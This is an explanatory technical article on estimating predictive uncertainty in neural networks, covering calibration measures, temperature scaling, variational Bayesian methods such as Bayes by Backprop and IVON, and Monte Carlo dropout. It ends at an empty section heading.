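# Bayesian neural networks, dropout and deep ensembles as rival ways to estimate predictive uncertainty

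## Predictive uncertainty in neural networks: the problem and the measures

A neural network computes its output from an input using many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm feeds the network examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the known answers. In a classification task, the output is a list of probabilities, one for each possible label, and predictive uncertainty is how widely those probabilities are spread across the labels. It is low for a photograph that gets 0.99 for "cat" and much higher for one that gets 0.40 for "cat" and 0.35 for "dog". A car can switch to another sensor when its camera system reports low confidence, and a clinic can pass a doubtful scan to a doctor. Both uses depend on the probabilities matching how often the labels are correct, and in ordinary networks they often do not.

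Between 2015 and 2019, researchers proposed several ways to estimate predictive uncertainty, and three drew most of the attention. Bayesian neural networks replace each fixed weight with a probability distribution. Dropout switches units off at random during training, and Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) continues to do so at prediction time. Deep ensembles average the probabilities from several ordinary networks, each trained from different random starting weights.

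### Why an ordinary network can be confidently wrong

The last step of a classifier turns raw scores, called logits, into probabilities by means of the softmax function. For logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ over $K$ classes, class $k$ receives

$$\pi_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1}+\dots+e^{z_K}}.$$

Only the differences between logits matter, and a large difference pushes one probability very close to 1.

Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, illustrated the problem with a sketch of a two-class classifier that has a single input and training data only in a strip in the middle of the input's range. Training produces one curve for the logit, which continues outside the strip even though no data constrain it there. At a point $x^*$ far from the strip, the softmax assigns class 1 a probability of 1. Suppose, for example, that the data lie between −1 and 1 and the gap between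 the two logits is $2x$. The favoured class gets a probability of 0.88 at the edge of the data, $x=1$, and 0.99995 at $x=5$, where there are no examples. The sketch also has a shaded band around the curve to represent uncertainty about the function itself. Passing the whole band through the softmax represents the uncertainty at $x^*$ better, because functions that agree on the data can disagree far from it.

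In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that networks built from the common ReLU unit, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, can become arbitrarily confident far from their training data. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is a straight-line (affine) function inside each. A ray outward from the origin eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From there every logit changes linearly with distance, so for almost every direction the gap between the largest logit and the rest grows without limit and the top probability tends to 1. The theorem needs unbounded inputs, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded. The softmax alone does not explain the overconfidence, because Hein and colleagues also proved that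 radial basis function networks, whose units respond to the distance from stored points, give nearly uniform probabilities far from their data.

Neural networks can also be overconfident on familiar inputs. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The five-layer network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

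### Averaging over weights

The Bayesian remedy starts from the observation that many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well. Write $w$ for the weights and $D$ for the training data. The *prior* $p(w)$ is a probability distribution over weights chosen before seeing any data. The *likelihood* $p(D\mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the training labels. Bayes' rule combines them into the *posterior*, the distribution over weights after seeing the data:

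$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{\int p(D\mid w')\,p(w')\,dw'}.$$

The *predictive distribution* is the set of probabilities that a model assigns to the possible outputs $y$ for one input $x$. For a Bayesian it comes from the *Bayesian model average*, in which every setting of the weights makes a prediction and counts in proportion to its posterior probability:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw.$$

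Suppose only two settings of the network's weights were possible, with posterior probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and that they assigned "cat" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.20. The average weighted by the posterior is 0.67, so disagreement between plausible networks makes the prediction less certain.

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, describe ordinary training as a crude form of Bayesian model averaging that puts all the posterior probability on a single best setting of the weights. This loses little if the posterior has one sharp peak. But modern networks usually have far more weights than the data can determine, so the posterior is spread over many settings that make different predictions, and averaging should help most in that case.

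Nobody can compute the integral for a network of practical size. It runs over every weight at once, and so does the one in the denominator of Bayes' rule. Trying just ten values per weight in a toy network of 100 weights would take $10^{100}$ evaluations, each requiring a pass through the training data, and image classifiers have hundreds of thousands of weights or many millions. Algebra offers no way round, since, as Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, point out, the form of a neural network does not lend itself to exact integration. Practical methods therefore take a handful of weight settings $w_1,\dots,w_S$ and average their predictions:

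$$p(y\mid x,D)\approx\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y\mid x,w_s).$$

Much of the contest between Bayesian networks, dropout and ensembles comes down to where those $S$ settings come from.

The literature distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the outcome itself. If half of all readers take a smudged digit for a 1 and half for a 7, collecting more smudged digits will not settle which it is. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. A network that has never processed an image from a certain type of scanner has epistemic uncertainty about such images, and training on a few thousand of them would remove much of it. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that the same variability can be either kind, depending on the model and the features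 it receives. For example, the smudged digit may stop being ambiguous if the model also receives the order of the pen strokes. The formulas that split a prediction's uncertainty into the two parts therefore give results that depend on the model and its features.

### Scoring a probability

A single forecast of 0.7 is neither right nor wrong, so any assessment needs many forecasts and a rule for scoring them. The *log-likelihood* of a model on $N$ test examples with true labels $y_n$ is

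$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(y_n\mid x_n),$$

and many papers report its negative, the negative log-likelihood (NLL), for which lower is better. The *Brier score* is the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the outcome,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(p(k\mid x_n)-t_{nk}\bigr)^2,$$

where $t_{nk}$ is 1 if $k$ is the true label of example $n$ and 0 otherwise. Lower is again better. Some authors leave out the factor $1/K$, so Brier scores from different papers are not always comparable.

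Both are *proper scoring rules*. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define the term as follows. Let $S(P,Q)$ be the expected score of forecast $P$ when outcomes follow the distribution $Q$, with higher scores better. The rule is proper if $S(Q,Q)\ge S(P,Q)$ for every $P$ and $Q$, and strictly proper if only $P=Q$ reaches the maximum. (Most recent work turns the sign round and treats scores as losses, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).) The two-class Brier score shows why the property holds. If the true probability of an event is $q$ and the forecaster states $p$, the expected score is

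$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The forecaster cannot change the second term. The first is zero only when $p=q$, so no other forecast can do better on average than the true distribution.

A single confident mistake can outweigh many good predictions under NLL. Giving the true label a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 to the total, as much as about 130 correct predictions at 90% confidence. The Brier score is bounded, so such a mistake affects it less. But in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) list insensitivity to the probabilities of rare events as a drawback of the Brier score.

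Classifiers are normally trained on the negative log-likelihood (NLL), a proper scoring rule, yet they still come out overconfident. A proper rule gives the true probabilities the best expected score on new outcomes, but training repeats the same examples. Once a network classifies nearly all of them correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by raising its confidence. Guo and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-100, where the NLL on test images rose late in training while the test error fell from 29% to 27%.

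*Calibration* is a narrower demand than a good score. It asks that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that of all predictions made with 80% confidence, 80% turn out correct. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts $N$ predictions into $M$ bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence (the probability of the predicted label) and compares average confidence with accuracy in each:

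$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

If a model makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and 70 are correct, they all fall in one bin, with weight $100/100=1$, accuracy 0.7 and confidence 0.9, so the ECE is $|0.7-0.9|=0.2$. In a two-class problem, the Brier score of the same predictions is 0.25. If the model's confidence had been 70% each time, the score would have been 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the 0.2 calibration gap.

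ECE is easy to interpret but also easy to game. Suppose a set of pictures is half cats and half dogs. A model that ignores the picture and always gives each label its base rate of 50% has an ECE of zero but is useless. A model that always gives its chosen label 90% and is right 85% of the time is useful, but its ECE is worse, at 0.05. The proper scores rank the second model higher, with a Brier score of 0.13 against 0.25 and an NLL of 0.43 against 0.69. Weather forecasters have long known about this problem. Gneiting and Raftery remark that forecasts that repeat the historical average are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning that they spread their probability too widely to be informative.

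Later work found a deeper fault in ECE. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider a forecaster who knows and reports the true probability of every event, each between 1/3 and 2/3. If ECE groups only identical forecasts, nearly every forecast is in a group of its own, and the honest forecaster's error is at least 1/3 however large the sample. Someone who always says 0.5 gets an error that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Binning reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The number of bins is also arbitrary, and it can change the result of a comparison. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, scored the same image classifiers with 5 bins and with 2,000, and the relation between calibration error and predictive quality reversed.

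Hartline and colleagues repair the measure by squaring the total gap inside each bin and dropping the usual division by bin size. The expected error then splits, like the Brier score above, into a part that honest reporting makes zero and a part that no report can change. The repair does not carry over to sequential forecasts, for which *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that no exactly truthful measure can also separate calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters in the limit of large samples. Ovadia and colleagues made their 2019 comparison years before this work. They kept the binned ECE because it was popular and intuitive, though they knew it was not a proper scoring rule. ECE values from that period are best read alongside accuracy and a proper score.

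### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides a trained network's logits by a single positive number $T$ before the softmax. A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities without changing the predicted label. Engineers choose the $T$ that minimizes NLL on held-out labelled examples.

Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer CIFAR-100 network from 16.5% to 1.3%, and the fit took a fraction of a second. They knew of no earlier use in calibration, but *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea to the statistician David Cox, who used the same parameter in 1958 to test whether a two-class forecaster's probabilities vary too much or too little. The method takes little compute and is the baseline that any more elaborate one has to beat. Its weakness is that it applies a single $T$, fitted on familiar data, to every input. In the setting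 of Hein and colleagues, the gaps between logits grow without limit as inputs move away from the training data, so a network whose logits are divided by a fixed number still becomes falsely certain, only farther from the data.

### Two ways to test beyond the training data

Most of the evidence about these methods comes from tests on data that differ from the training data. These tests take two forms, which need different scores. In the first, researchers damage the inputs without changing the correct label, for example by rotating a handwritten digit or blurring a photograph of a dog. This is a form of *dataset shift*. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 types of image corruption at five levels of severity. Because each input still has a correct label, accuracy, NLL, the Brier score and ECE all apply. Accuracy will drop as the damage increases, and a good method's confidence falls by the same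 amount.

The other test uses inputs from classes absent from the training data, often called *out-of-distribution* (OOD) inputs. Ovadia and colleagues gave street-view house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles. None of the network's possible answers is correct, so accuracy, NLL, Brier score and ECE cannot be used. Researchers instead look at the confidence or the *entropy* of the prediction, $-\sum_k \pi_k\log\pi_k$, which is zero when the prediction is certain and largest when all classes are equally probable. High entropy on OOD inputs is useful only if the network gives lower entropy to familiar inputs. Many papers therefore report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

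### The contest in dates

The Bayesian approach to neural networks dates from the 1990s. David MacKay worked out a practical Bayesian framework in 1992, and Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed fitting a simple distribution to the posterior in 1993. Radford Neal applied Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally demanding but asymptotically exact sampling method, in 1995. Alex Graves adapted Hinton and van Camp's idea to larger networks in 2011.

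The modern contest between these methods began in 2015, when Charles Blundell and three colleagues at Google DeepMind published Bayes by Backprop, which learns a mean and a spread for every weight by ordinary gradient descent. Gal and Ghahramani, at Cambridge, argued in 2016 that networks trained with dropout already perform approximate Bayesian inference and that users need only leave dropout on when making predictions. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016), released that December and formally published in 2017, proposed deep ensembles as a simpler alternative to Bayesian networks, including the method Blundell had helped develop the year before.

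Ovadia and colleagues published the large comparison under dataset shift in 2019, and ensembles performed best in most of it. Balaji Lakshminarayanan, first author of the ensembles paper, was one of the study's two corresponding authors, so a reader may fairly question the comparison's neutrality. However, the team tuned every method's settings by the same procedure on all datasets except ImageNet, the largest of their image sets, and released their code and the models' predictions so that anyone could recompute the scores.

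In *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, a note dated 30 December 2019, Wilson (2020) wrote that deep ensembles had been "mistaken as competing approaches to Bayesian methods" and were better understood as a way of approximating the Bayesian model average. On that view, deep ensembles, which had performed best in 2019, were themselves a Bayesian method.

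## Variational inference over network weights

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(w)$ that is easy to sample. Gradient descent adjusts $q(w)$ until it is as close to the posterior as its form allows, and samples from it provide the weight settings for the Bayesian model average.

### The objective

The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

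$$\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p]=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\right],$$

which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Putting the posterior from Bayes' rule in place of $p$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}[q(w)\,\|\,p(w\mid D)]=\mathrm{KL}[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)]-\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(D\mid w)]+\log p(D).$$

The last term contains the impossible integral over all the weights, but it is the same for every $q$. An optimizer can ignore it and minimize the rest:

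$$\mathcal{F}(q)=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)]}_{\text{complexity cost}}\;\underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(D\mid w)]}_{\text{data cost}}.$$

The data cost is the ordinary training loss, averaged over weights drawn from $q$. The complexity cost grows as $q$ moves away from the prior. For a single weight with $q=\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2)$ and prior $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, it equals $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1)-\log\sigma$. This is zero when $q$ equals the prior and 4.1 when $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=0.01$, so specifying the weight that precisely is worthwhile only if it lowers the data cost by more than 4.1.

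Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, arrived at this objective in 1993 through data compression. They imagined a sender who must transmit the correct training outputs to a receiver who has only the inputs. The sender transmits the network's weights and then its errors, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the length of the whole message. Imprecise weights take fewer bits to send but lead to larger errors.

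They tested the method by predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules using a network with 521 weights and only 105 training examples. Its squared error on new molecules was 0.286 times that of always guessing the mean. The ratio was 0.967 for the same network with no penalty on its weights and 0.317 with ordinary weight decay, which penalizes squared weights. To get this result, they had to start with the complexity cost multiplied by 0.05 and raise the factor to 1 in stages. When they applied the full cost from the beginning, the optimizer made all the weights equal and the network always output the training mean. They called it "a serious embarrassment" that this useless solution had the lowest $\mathcal{F}$ of any they found.

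Their exact calculation worked only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. In *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011), Graves instead estimated the data cost by sampling weights, so the method could train almost any network. On a speech recognition benchmark, his network of 139,536 weights got 23.8% of speech sounds wrong, against 27.1% with ordinary training. He made the test predictions with each weight at its most probable value, without averaging over different weights, so the experiment tested whether variational inference reduces overfitting, not whether it estimates uncertainty well.

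### Bayes by Backprop

Graves's gradient for the spread of each weight was approximate, because it used a squared first derivative in place of a second derivative. Blundell and colleagues removed the approximation. Bayes by Backprop stores two numbers for each weight, a mean $\mu$ and a number $\rho$ that sets the spread through $\sigma=\log(1+e^{\rho})$, which is always positive. The distribution is *mean-field*, meaning that every weight varies independently of the others. With $\theta=(\mu,\rho)$, each training step goes as follows:

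1. Draw noise $\epsilon$ from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ for every weight and set $w=\mu+\sigma\epsilon$.
2. Run the network with these weights and compute $f(w,\theta)=\log q(w\mid\theta)-\log p(w)-\log p(D\mid w)$, a one-sample estimate of $\mathcal{F}$.
3. Find $\partial f/\partial w$ by ordinary backpropagation and use it in both gradients:

$$\Delta_\mu=\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial\mu},\qquad \Delta_\rho=\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\,\frac{\epsilon}{1+e^{-\rho}}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial\rho}.$$

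4. Move $\mu$ and $\rho$ a small step against their gradients.

Step 1 is the *reparameterization trick*. It puts all the randomness into $\epsilon$, so $w$ is differentiable with respect to both $\mu$ and $\rho$. For example, if $\mu=0.5$ and $\rho=-1$, then $\sigma$ is about 0.31, and a draw of $\epsilon=1.2$ gives $w\approx0.88$. If the training loss rises steeply with $w$ at that point, its gradient with respect to $\rho$ is positive, and the update narrows the spread. The $\log q$ term widens the spread, and training settles where the two effects balance.

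The choice of prior mattered a great deal. Blundell and colleagues used a mixture of two Gaussians centred on zero, one wide and one very narrow, so that many weights stay close to zero while a few can grow large. They chose the two widths and the mixing proportion on held-out data and kept them fixed during training. When they also let the optimizer adjust the prior, it quickly adapted to the poor initial weights and results got worse.

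Blundell and colleagues also had to divide the complexity cost among minibatches, the small groups of examples used in each training step, because the cost applies only once to the whole dataset. Graves gave each of $M$ minibatches an equal share, $1/M$, but they preferred to give minibatch $i$ the share $2^{M-i}/(2^M-1)$. The first minibatch then carries about half the cost and the second about a quarter. With 50,000 training images in minibatches of 128, the first ten of roughly 390 minibatches carry 99.9% of the cost. The later steps in each pass through the data are almost ordinary training with noisy weights.

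The main experiment tested networks with two hidden layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 test digits that each network got wrong.

| Training method | 400 units per layer | 800 units | 1200 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.83 | 1.84 | 1.88 |
| Dropout | 1.51 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Bayes by Backprop, Gaussian prior | 1.82 | 1.99 | 2.04 |
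| Bayes by Backprop, scale-mixture prior | 1.36 | 1.34 | 1.32 |

At 1200 units, the gap between 1.32% and 1.36% is four misclassified digits. The choice of prior mattered much more, and with a plain Gaussian prior the larger networks did worse than networks trained in the ordinary way. These error rates count only wrong labels, so they don't measure the quality of the predicted probabilities. The evidence on uncertainty was a plot of a fitted curve whose error band widened where there were no data, and a simulated game of choosing which mushrooms to eat.

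### Two weights and one observation

Blundell and colleagues mentioned that variational methods are known to underestimate uncertainty. A model with two weights is enough to show how this happens. Give $w_1$ and $w_2$ independent $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ priors, and suppose that the only data are one measurement of $w_1+w_2$ with noise of variance 1. The posterior can then be worked out exactly. Its covariance matrix is

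$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The measurement reduces the variance of $w_1+w_2$ from 2 under the prior to 2/3. The variance of $w_1-w_2$ stays at 2, because the measurement gives no information about the difference.

A mean-field $q$ cannot represent the negative correlation between the two weights. If each weight has variance $s$, the complexity cost is $s-\log s$ plus terms that do not involve $s$, and the noise in the weights adds $s$ to the data cost. The total, $2s-\log s$, is smallest at $s=1/2$, which gives both the sum and the difference of the weights variance 1. The exact posterior variance is 2/3 for the sum, which was measured, and 2 for the difference, about which there are no data, so $q$ is too uncertain about the sum and too certain about the difference. A linear model with these weights, trained at the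 input $(1,1)$, would therefore be overconfident at the input $(1,-1)$.

The mismatch on the measured quantity grows with the number of weights. With 100 weights and one measurement of their sum, the true posterior variance of the sum is 0.99, but the mean-field variance is 50. The mean-field approximation gives each weight a moderate amount of independent noise, which adds up in the sum, the one quantity the data determined.

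Hinton and van Camp had already wondered how much they lost by ignoring correlations, which David MacKay had told them were significant around the solutions that ordinary training finds. They hoped that a network trained with independent noise would move to a region of weight space where the correlations were weaker, since the objective penalizes correlated noise. A linear model like the one above has no such region, because its posterior covariance is the same everywhere, but a nonlinear network might have one.

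### Reducing the noise in training

Sampling the weights also makes the gradients noisy. Drawing separate weights for every example is slow, so standard implementations make one draw for a whole minibatch. Every example then has the same random error, which a larger minibatch does not average away. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, pointed out that the weights affect the loss only through the total input to each unit, $b=\sum_i a_iw_i$, where the $a_i$ are the signals from the layer below. If the weights are independent Gaussians, $b$ is also Gaussian, with mean $\sum_i a_i\mu_i$ and variance $\sum_i a_i^2\sigma_i^2$, so a program can draw $b$ directly for each example. For a layer with 1000 inputs and 1000 units, this takes a thousand random numbers per example instead of a million. On MNIST, the variance of the top layer's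 gradients early in training was 7,800 with this method, against 49,000 with one draw of the weights per minibatch. One pass through the data took 7.4 seconds, against 1,635 seconds with separate weights for each example.

This *local reparameterization* is exact only for fully connected layers, but image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at many positions. *Flipout* (Wen, Vicol and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that works for both. It draws one set of weight noise per minibatch, then flips the signs of the noise in a different random pattern for each example. Because Gaussian noise is symmetric around zero, each example still gets noise with the right distribution, and most of the shared error disappears. In large-batch training with Bayes by Backprop, Flipout needed about a third as many steps. Each step took twice as much computation, so training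 was about 1.5 times faster overall.

Neither technique changes the mean-field assumption. Matrix-Gaussian posteriors relax it by giving each layer one covariance matrix for the rows of its weight matrix and another for the columns. For a layer of 1000 by 1000 weights, these two matrices have about a million distinct entries in total, whereas a full covariance would have about 500 billion. In the two-weight model, the matrix-Gaussian family contains the exact posterior. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) saves more parameters by writing each weight matrix as a product $AB^\top$ of two thin matrices, with distributions over $A$ and $B$. Weights that share a factor are correlated. At rank 10, the two factors of a 1000-by-1000 layer have only 20,000 entries, but $q$ gives zero probability to any weight matrix of higher rank.

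### Why large networks were harder

These improvements did not make variational training work well for deep residual networks, the standard image classifiers of the late 2010s, whose layers each add a correction to their input. The method did poorly in the 2019 comparison, and *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) describes a common belief by then that it could not deliver both accuracy and good uncertainty estimates for large networks. The paper lists several proposed explanations, including high-variance gradients, poor priors and the relative weight of the two costs. The optimizer must also fit twice as many numbers. In a deep network, the independent noise from each layer's weights passes through all the layers above it, so the problem in the 100-weight example can compound.

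One common remedy was to shrink the complexity cost. Kingma and colleagues divided it by three in one variant, which seemed to prevent underfitting and gave their best results. But a $q$ fitted this way approximates a sharper distribution than the posterior, so its spread no longer represents the uncertainty given by Bayes' rule.

Another line of work changed the optimizer. *Natural-gradient* methods measure a step by how much it changes the distribution $q$, rather than how much it changes $\mu$ and $\sigma$. For a Gaussian $q$, the update looks much like Adam, the standard optimizer for deep networks, which gives each weight its own step size. By 2019 researchers had used such a method to train networks on ImageNet, but it needed the squared gradient of each example, which doubled the computation.

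### IVON and its successors

Shen and colleagues removed that expense with an optimizer called Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON). It samples $w$ from $q$, computes the usual minibatch gradient $g$ at $w$, and estimates the curvature of the loss for each weight as

$$\hat h=g\,\frac{w-\mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

If the loss curves upwards, the gradient tends to be larger when $w$ lies above its mean and smaller when it lies below, so $\hat h$ is positive on average. IVON keeps a running average $h$ of these estimates, divides the step for $\mu$ by $h+\delta$, and sets

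$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{\lambda(h+\delta)},$$

where $\delta$ is the weight decay, which plays the part of the prior, and $\lambda$ is normally the number of training examples. Weights on which the loss depends sharply get a narrow spread. The spread thus comes almost free, from the same quantity that sets the step size.

Shen and colleagues used IVON to train a language model of 773 million weights from scratch, with nearly the same amount of computation as AdamW, a common version of Adam. The model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on held-out text was 12.6, against 13.0 with AdamW. On ImageNet, IVON trained a residual network with 26 million weights to 77.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.022, compared with 76.6% and 0.038 for stochastic gradient descent (SGD). IVON's advantage over AdamW was larger, but SGD is the stronger baseline for image classifiers. Much of the calibration gain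 came from averaging the predictions of 64 sampled networks. With the weights fixed at their means, the ECE was 0.035, close to SGD's 0.038.

Their comparison on CIFAR-10, using a small residual network, put IVON beside its rivals:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, one network | 91.86 | 0.288 | 0.040 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.09 | 0.289 | 0.053 |
| MC dropout | 91.85 | 0.242 | 0.008 |
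| IVON | 92.71 | 0.219 | 0.008 |
| Deep ensemble of five networks | 93.57 | 0.198 | 0.014 |
| Five IVON models combined | 94.37 | 0.179 | 0.029 |

Bayes by Backprop was no better than a single ordinary network on any of the three measures. IVON was the best method that trains only one model, but the deep ensemble, which needed five training runs, beat it on accuracy and NLL. Combining five IVON models gave the best NLL, so IVON and ensembling work well together. IVON does not work well with batch normalization, which standard residual networks use, and averaging over many samples adds computation to each prediction.

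More recent work has applied IVON mainly to fine-tuning existing models. In *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025) used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains small added matrices, to fine-tune a language model with about 3 billion weights on six question-answering datasets. Average accuracy rose from 79.5% with AdamW to 80.7% with IVON, and ECE fell from 18.7% to 10.1%. A version of Bayes by Backprop adapted to LoRA was less accurate, at 78.4%, but its ECE was 5.4% and its NLL was 0.52, against 0.65 for IVON. Bayes by Backprop therefore gave better probabilities than IVON in this setting, where only a small fraction of the weights is uncertain. The main comparison omits an obvious baseline, AdamW with temperature scaling. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) had also found that Bayes by Backprop, applied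 only to the last layer of fine-tuned language models, was far more accurate than the other methods they tried.

*Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) extended IVON to models that answer questions about audio recordings, and *DP-IVON-Gradsq* (2026) extended it to training that protects the privacy of individual examples. To avoid mode collapse, in which $q$ covers one peak of the posterior and misses the rest, Kim (2026), in *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the KL objective with one that matches the slopes of the log-densities of $q$ and the posterior. The method scales to Vision Transformers, a large type of image network.

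Some of the newest work uses the spread of the weights to help models explore during training. Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, used reinforcement learning to train two language models, each with 7 billion weights, with rewards for correct answers. They sampled several versions of the weights from IVON's $q$ so that the model would try more varied solutions. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 43.0% to 44.0% for one model and from 45.4% to 46.9% for the other. The smaller gain is only about twice the standard error of either average. The scores measure how often the answers are correct, so they don't show whether the models' probabilities improved.

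## Dropout read as approximate Bayesian inference

Bayes by Backprop doubles the number of parameters and needs its own training procedure. Gal and Ghahramani's interpretation of dropout avoids both, because ordinary dropout training already provides the variational distribution.

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012 to reduce overfitting. For each training example, dropout keeps each unit of a layer with probability $p$ and otherwise sets its output to zero. A unit cannot come to depend on one particular other unit, because that unit may be missing at the next step. At prediction time, ordinary dropout keeps every unit and multiplies the weights by $p$, so that signals have the same average size as in training. MC dropout instead averages the outputs of several passes through the network, each with its own random mask.

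### From random masks to a variational distribution

Let $M$ be the matrix of weights leading out of a layer, with one column for each unit. Setting unit $j$ to zero has the same effect as setting column $j$ of $M$ to zero. A network with dropout is therefore a network with random weight matrices

$$W_i=M_i\,\mathrm{diag}(z_i),\qquad z_{ij}\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_i),$$

where $z_{ij}$ is 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise. Gal and Ghahramani took the distribution of these matrices as the variational distribution $q$. Its adjustable parameters are the ordinary weights $M_i$.

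They then compared the variational objective with the dropout training loss. Training with one random mask per example gives an unbiased estimate of the data cost. For the complexity cost they chose a Gaussian prior with variance $1/l^2$ on each weight. The number $l$ is the prior *length-scale*, and a short one allows large weights and rapidly varying functions. The cost then comes to approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}p_il^2\|M_i\|^2$ per layer plus a constant, which has the form of weight decay. In regression, the likelihood also needs a *precision* $\tau$, which is one over the variance of the noise in the outputs. Dividing everything by $\tau N$, where $N$ is the number of training examples, gives

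$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\tfrac12\|y_n-\hat y_n\|^2+\sum_i\frac{p_il^2}{2\tau N}\|M_i\|^2,$$

along with a similar small term for the biases, the constants that each unit adds to its input. This is the usual dropout loss if the weight decay $\lambda$ equals the factor in front of $\|M_i\|^2$, which means that

$$\tau=\frac{pl^2}{2N\lambda}.$$

With $p=0.9$, $l=1$, 1,000 examples and a weight decay of $2.25\times10^{-5}$, the precision $\tau$ is 20 and the implied noise variance is 0.05. With ten times as much data and the same weight decay, the implied noise variance rises to 0.5, although the noise in the data has not changed. The weight decay has to shrink as the data grow. In their experiments, Gal and Ghahramani searched for the best $\tau$ on held-out data and calculated the weight decay from it.

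They stated the result for a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the outputs at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with correlations given by a covariance function that measures how alike two inputs are. A deep Gaussian process feeds the output of one such random function into the next. If the covariance function is an average over infinitely many random hidden units, replacing that average with a finite sample turns each Gaussian process into a network layer with Gaussian weights. *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (2015) restates the argument directly for Bayesian neural networks, without the Gaussian process.

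### The predictive mean and variance

If $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_T$ are the outputs from $T$ random passes with the same input, the estimates for regression are

$$\mathrm{mean}\approx\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\hat y_t,\qquad \mathrm{variance}\approx\tau^{-1}+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\hat y_t^2-\mathrm{mean}^2.$$

Suppose four passes give 1.8, 2.2, 2.4 and 1.6, and the precision $\tau$ is 20. The mean is 2.0. The squared deviations are 0.04, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.16, which average 0.10, and the noise adds $1/\tau = 0.05$. The predictive variance is therefore 0.15, a standard deviation of about 0.39. The 0.10 is the epistemic part, from disagreement between masks, and the 0.05 is the aleatoric part. Because $\tau$ is the same for every input, only the disagreement can make the predictive variance differ between inputs. Classification has no separate noise term, and the prediction is the average of the softmax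 probabilities across passes.

### The demonstrations

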